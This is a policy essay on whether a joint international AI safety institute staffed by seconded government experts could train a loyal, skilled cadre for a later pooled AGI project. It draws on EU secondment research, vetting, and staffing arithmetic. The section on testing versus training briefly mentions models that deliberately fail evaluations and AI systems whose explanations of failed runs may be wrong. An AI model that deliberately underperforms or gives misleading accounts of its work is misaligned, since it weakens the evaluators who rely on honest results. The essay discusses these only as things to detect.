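At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to launch a network of their publicly backed AI safety bodies. The UK government said the network would build "complementarity and interoperability" between the members' technical work, a phrase that suits separate organizations that want their results to fit together. The members first called it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and their mission statement planned shared research results, common testing practices and joint tests. They have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes the work of testing models rather than building them.

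In a pilot test, the network used two software platforms for evaluating models, Inspect and Moonshot. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that two members had developed these platforms without international cooperation. For a joint test of this kind, officials have to agree on what to measure and compare the results, but they can work from their own offices under their own managers.

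Pairs of governments have also made agreements. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, cites a partnership between the United States and Britain in April 2024, one between Singapore and Britain in November 2024, and a joint statement by Britain and Canada in June 2025. These may lead to staff exchanges. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI site, lists personnel exchanges, joint tests and workshops among the things that institutes could do. An occasional exchange would put one or two people at a time into another country's national institute as guests.

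*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed joint funding that could help the network establish a secretariat. It also proposed working groups, some permanent and some for a single project. A secretariat would be useful but much smaller than a research institute, and working groups bring people together in much the same way as the EU committees do.

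The EU AI Office is the closest existing thing to full-time work under common management. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*, it evaluates general-purpose models for serious risks, enforces the EU's AI Act and is part of a European Commission department. The Commission can therefore take on seconded national experts there on the same terms as Mette. An expert from Lisbon and one from Helsinki could spend three years testing models for the same head of unit. But the Office is a regulator with 46.5 million euros in setup funding, and its staff examine models that others have developed.

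A few people may already have the kind of posting the cadre claim requires, but at a regulator within the EU. Cooperation between the EU, the United States and Asia is mostly among people who work for their own governments and meet occasionally.

### Time together and what remains of it

The research on committees gives little reason to expect that periodic contact through the network will change anyone's loyalty. A joint institute would be more likely to, because Claire would work with the same people every day, take instructions from a common director and have little to do with Ottawa. If she is like the Dutch secondees, she will probably feel strongly attached to the institute while she is there.

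The loyalties that matter for a later project are those secondees hold after they leave the institute. Fewer than half of the former Dutch secondees still felt strongly loyal to the Commission, and nobody knows how much of that loyalty the posting had caused. The cause may not matter to a pooled project that only wants to fill posts, because it could hire people who favoured international cooperation whether they came to that view before or during their time at the institute.

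The cause of the staff's loyalty matters to a government deciding whether to pay for the institute. If the institute mainly attracts people who were already willing to work for a common project, that project could have found many of them without it. The institute would still have been useful for bringing them together and teaching them to work with one another, but it wouldn't have created their loyalty.

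Claire might also never go home, like the secondees in Brussels who take permanent European jobs. Staff who stay in international posts don't need a loyalty that would last through years back in a ministry. If the joint institute were still running when the pooled project opened, it could transfer them there.

### When member states disagree

Suppose Claire finds a weakness in an American company's model. The institute wants to tell all members at once, but the US government wants a month to fix it first and asks the Canadian government to keep its people quiet. The Canadian government then tells Claire to say nothing. Whatever she feels about the institute, she has a reason to comply, because she has a mortgage and a job in Ottawa to go back to.

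The UN cases and the end of the American and Russian laboratory work are discouraging on this point, though they don't prove that Claire would obey. Nobody has good evidence that a few years in a shared workplace would lead her to disobey.

Chatham House thinks that CERN's structure offers some protection. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, which decides by simple majority. That should prevent one government from taking over the institute, but it doesn't protect the staff from a quarrel among governments, because governments still make up the council. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the council suspended Russia's scientific observer status. Governments rather than physicists made that decision, though it may well have been right.

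A state can also withdraw from a joint project. In Belfield's allied project, withdrawal is the smaller partners' main power, since he expects the US government to make the decisions. A state that withdrew from an institute staffed by secondees could take its people with it, and the damage would depend on who they were. If the institute's few engineers who had trained a frontier model all came from the United States, an American withdrawal would remove most of the skill that the cadre was supposed to have.

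### Testing a model and training one

After three years of testing whether models can help someone break into a computer network, Claire will be good at designing tests and at telling whether a model can't do a task or is deliberately failing it. A training engineer, by contrast, has to work out why a model has stopped improving halfway through a run on tens of thousands of chips. The cause could be bad data, a faulty connection or a poor choice of settings, and every day of delay is very expensive. Claire could learn to do this work, but testing finished models won't teach her how.

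*International Institutions for Advanced AI* explains how much a safety institute can do without knowing how to build advanced models. Researchers can develop tests and search for dangerous behaviour by questioning a model through an interface, without seeing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Those who study a model's inner workings do need the weights, but perhaps not those of the latest models. Companies have strong commercial reasons to limit access, since a person with deeper access could copy the weights or learn how to reproduce the model.

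Geopolitical rivalry may also limit what the staff learn. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* argues that rivals could cooperate more easily on protocols and on ways to verify claims about AI systems than on evaluations or shared infrastructure. The wider an institute's membership, the more it may have to stick to subjects that teach its staff little about building models.

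Brundage's plan gives some reason for more optimism, because safety staff would supervise large numbers of AI systems doing safety research, which would be good practice for pooled development. If AI takes over much of the engineering, a person who can direct and check its work may be more useful to a pooled project than one who can repair a training run by hand. This would help Claire considerably. Someone would still have to recognize when the AI's explanation of a failed run was wrong, which is easier for a person who has seen some failed runs.

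The institute could also recruit people who already have the skill. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests giving safety researchers at AI companies a second appointment at the joint project. They would bring recent knowledge of how companies develop models, and their companies might object less to sharing them than to losing them altogether. But the institute wouldn't have trained them, and they would have a third loyalty, to a company that may own the model under study.

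Alternatively, the institute could train large models itself. Juijn and colleagues expect this to give researchers experience with big projects and difficult hardware. It is probably the only reliable way to produce staff who can build such models. But an institute that trains frontier models is already doing pooled development, so it needs the money, the chips and the political agreement that these staff were supposed to make easier to reach.

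### Clearance and authority

A pooled project would have to protect its model weights from the world's best spies, so its staff could face the kinds of restrictions Belfield describes at government facilities. Many of these facilities accept only citizens, sometimes only those born in the country, and reject people with close friends or family in hostile states. Vetting can cover finances, drug use and sexual preferences, and employees may need approval to attend a conference abroad.

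Claire's friendships with foreign colleagues are supposed to be part of what makes her valuable as a member of the cadre, but a vetting officer may ask about each of them. If all the institute's member countries are close allies, this problem is probably manageable, because countries such as the United States, Britain and Canada already share highly sensitive intelligence. If China is a member, an American who spent three years working with Chinese researchers and stayed in touch with them might find it harder to get clearance than one who never worked abroad.

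Brundage would also consider dividing up the project's secrets so that any one leaker could reveal only some of them. He admits that this would be hard on the project's culture and might go too far. It would also prevent people who had learned to work together from doing so.

Belfield uses the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, as a warning about secrecy. The project also shows that governments can supply staff for shared work and gain little from it. Britain and Canada contributed research and some scientists, but the United States excluded both from its decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war. Vetting also failed to stop Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the project.

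Belfield expects an allied AI project to keep its computers in the United States, with American agencies running security and the other governments mostly notified or consulted rather than given a vote. Staff with a common loyalty could still end up working for one government if it owns the computers. Canada, for example, might contribute staff without gaining much say over what they build.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a project with still more authority. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) It argues that most of the gains would come from a project that had a monopoly on developing AGI, in practice or by law, and also kept the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. Governments would have to stop their own companies from competing with the project, which is a far greater commitment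 than lending an institute twelve engineers.

Some governments do want stronger common institutions. According to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 political leaders endorsed a statement that September asking UN members to explore a new body for standards and verification. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. The statement doesn't create the body, which would check AI systems but not build them. Most leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so those two governments' consent matters most for pooled development, and neither has so far endorsed even this milder proposal.

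Former secondees might change their governments' minds, but each government would have few of them. If ten countries sent equal shares of 240 people over six years, each would have 24, most of them in the middle ranks. Many of the Dutch secondees couldn't interest their own managers in what they had learned in Brussels.

### What becomes of 240 former secondees

A small calculation can show how these conditions combine. Every number in it is an assumption, and the results are not a forecast.

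Suppose the institute has 120 secondees, who all stay for exactly three years and are then replaced by a new group. Just before the third group leaves at the end of year nine, there are 240 former secondees. Suppose also that, like the former Dutch secondees, 42 per cent of them feel strongly loyal to the host and 70 per cent to the wider system, here international cooperation on AI. Finally, suppose that between 10 and 30 per cent of them could help run a frontier training project, and that loyal people are as likely to have the skill as anyone else.

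| Who counts towards the cadre | Former secondees | If 10 per cent have the skill | If 30 per cent have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those strongly loyal to the institute (42 per cent) | 101 | 10 | 30 |
| Those strongly loyal to the wider system (70 per cent) | 168 | 17 | 50 |
| Everyone, whatever their loyalty | 240 | 24 | 72 |

Juijn and colleagues assumed a staff of 3,000 for their European project, of which 10 to 30 people would be 0.3 to 1 per cent. But a cadre is only the core of a staff, and 30 experienced people who each led a team of 100 could make a real difference. Ten people would each have to lead 300, which is hard to imagine for former evaluators.

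The number could easily be lower. The Dutch researchers reached only 56 per cent of the former secondees they looked for. At the same rate, only 6 to 17 of the 10 to 30 people could be reached. Some of those would then fail security checks, and others would decline because they had children in school in Ottawa or a better offer from a company. Skills also go out of date. Belfield expects a new generation of frontier models every one to two years, so by the end of year nine, people from the first group would have been away for three to six generations.

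The estimate could also be higher, because the table leaves out the 120 people still at the institute. If 70 per cent of them are strongly loyal to it, the rate among Dutch secondees in post, and they have the same range of skill as the people in the table, they would add 8 to 25 people, bringing the total to about 18 to 55. Serving staff are a third of everyone who has worked there, but they would supply nearly half of the cadre. They would also have the most recent skills, and the project would not have to track them down. A pooled project would therefore benefit more from the institute if it opened while the institute was still running.

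The size of the cadre depends more on the assumption about skill than on the one about loyalty. Raising the loyal share from 42 to 100 per cent makes the cadre 2.4 times as large, while raising the skilled share from 10 to 30 per cent triples it. The institute also has more influence over skill, because it can choose whom it hires and what they work on but can't require them to feel loyal. If the institute only tests models, the skilled share may be below 10 per cent.

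### A cadre without a change of loyalty

Someone who favours a joint institute could reply that loyalty doesn't matter here, because a project team needs people who use the same methods, know whom to call and trust each other's work. Claire can meet all of these needs and remain as loyal to Canada as she was when she arrived. The bottom row of the table would then be the right one.

Much of the evidence supports this. American and Russian weapons scientists did serious work together while staying loyal to their own countries, and JET's scientists set records while fighting over their pay. Role-playing alone would also be enough for a pooled project, as long as the project told Claire what to do and its members weren't in open conflict.

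Early-career exchanges also give a little support. *SMARTHEP* (2026) describes a network that trained doctoral students to analyse data in real time, at CERN's largest particle collider and in industry. Each student spent several months with a supervisor elsewhere in the network. The paper credits the students' teamwork, for example at programming events, with "building lasting collaborations that extend beyond the lifetime of the project". It also reports that supervisors set up similar exchanges at their own universities, so a way of working can spread to people who did not go on the original exchanges. However, this is the network's own account, and it was published too early to show whether the collaborations will last ten years.

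The reply is weaker on contacts, because the Dutch secondees kept theirs up mainly when their next jobs required it. Six years after Claire left, her former colleagues might be in six different organizations, and the tests they designed together might be obsolete. A yearly meeting would help them stay in touch, but they would have to go on working together to keep their methods current.

It also leaves out the member who behaves badly. Claire can't quietly steer a whole training run to suit Canada, because too many people would notice. But the model's weights are a computer file, and one person with enough access could copy them. The project could protect the file without relying on her loyalty, for example by requiring several people to approve any copy. But strict controls limit what colleagues can share and whom they can talk to, so relying on them instead of loyalty gives up some of the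 easy cooperation that made the cadre attractive.

A bigger difficulty for the reply is that AI companies already employ many people with shared methods and contacts. Brundage notes that so many people move between companies and countries that companies find it hard to keep a lead through secrecy. In Belfield's plan, the pooled project eventually absorbs the remaining private and national frontier projects. Many of its engineers would then come from the companies, already trained and often already acquainted.

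If loyalty doesn't matter, a pooled project doesn't need the institute to supply its builders, but the institute's former staff could still be useful in other positions. They would know how to test a model in a way that several governments accept, and which requests for information worry foreign ministry officials. The project would need people with this knowledge, probably dozens of them, and company engineers are unlikely to have learned it at work. The evidence supports this more modest claim better than the original one.

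### Employment terms that would help

A joint institute that wanted to produce even this smaller group would have to decide how to employ its staff, and most of the choices that would help also have drawbacks.

| Choice | What it would do for a cadre | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct employment instead of secondment | The institute decides on promotion, and trained people don't have to leave | Governments have less control and get less expertise back, so fewer may join |
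| Six-year terms instead of three | People have more time to use what they learned in the slow first months | With 120 posts, there would be 120 former secondees at the end of year nine instead of 240 |
| Equal pay for equal work | It removes the grievance that split JET's staff | Somebody has to pay the difference, and home employers may object |
| A strong right to return | Good people with secure jobs dare to come | The home employer keeps its hold over their careers |
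| Recruitment before the age of 30 | People may be easier to influence and have decades of work ahead of them | They can't lead a large project for some years |

Longer postings look better than the number of alumni suggests. If the institute takes a year to make someone useful, a three-year posting gives two useful years and a six-year posting gives five. The evidence that longer stays increase attachment is weak, but people almost certainly need time to learn a difficult job. Few governments would willingly lend a good engineer for six years, so three years with an easy extension may be the most an institute can get.

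The right to return is harder to settle, because it protects Claire but also gives her a reason to please the Canadian government. One solution would be to guarantee her a post at her old rank or higher, and to give her managers in Ottawa no say over how she acted at the institute. The guarantee would protect her from a petty superior but, as the UN cases suggest, not from a government determined to punish her.

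Pay would be the most expensive problem. Juijn and colleagues assume an average of 500,000 euros a year for each member of staff, because companies offer top researchers very large sums. A staff of 120 would cost 60 million euros a year, more than the entire setup funding of the EU AI Office. An institute that paid its engineers company rates and its secondees civil service rates would repeat JET's mistake of unequal pay, with a wider gap. Company researchers who held second appointments at the institute could widen the gap further if they kept their company shares.

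Petropoulos and colleagues suggest combining in-house teams with outside researchers who work under programme directors. They want the in-house teams partly for security and partly so that people can exchange ideas quickly. A joint safety institute could adapt this by directly employing a permanent core to run its computers and sensitive research, with secondees working beside them for a few years. The core would then be the trained staff for pooled development, and the former secondees would mostly be useful contacts in their own governments. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer the legal form of a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU can set up with partners for a research programme. JET was also a Joint Undertaking, under a separate treaty on nuclear energy, so the legal form alone won't prevent a dispute over who employs the staff.

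Hooghe's finding about officials who joined the Commission in their twenties is a tentative reason to include some young people. They would need senior colleagues who had trained large models, whom the institute would have to hire from companies. A host may get little in return at first. One company in the SMARTHEP network found that its two students took a lot of time compared with the immediate commercial gain, although they produced joint articles.

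### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. The leaders' statement later that month also asked for independent evaluators with enough access to assess risks.

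The danger is that these evaluators will become attached to their hosts. An evaluator who spends a year at a company will eat with its engineers, depend on them for explanations and probably come to like them. She may then have to write a report that delays the model they have worked on all year. If embedded evaluators grow as attached to their hosts as the Dutch secondees did to their Commission departments, some will give the company the benefit of the doubt without noticing.

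Evaluators' role may protect them to some extent from becoming loyal to the company. The Commission asks secondees to serve it, while an evaluator's job is to find fault, and people often do what their role requires even among friends. The evidence on committee delegates also suggests that it matters who gives the instructions, so an outside body should employ the evaluators, set their tasks and decide on their promotion. It should also call them often, so that they don't come to feel closer to the company than to the outside body.

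Most of the terms that would help a joint institute keep its staff attached to it should therefore be reversed for evaluators posted to a company. They should have fairly short postings, no company shares and no job offer from the company at the end. An evaluator on a short posting may leave just as she has worked out where to look, so her replacement should arrive a few months before she goes. Equal treatment is a partial exception. An evaluator needs to see the same documents and attend the same meetings as the company's own staff, but she shouldn't get a bonus when the model is released.
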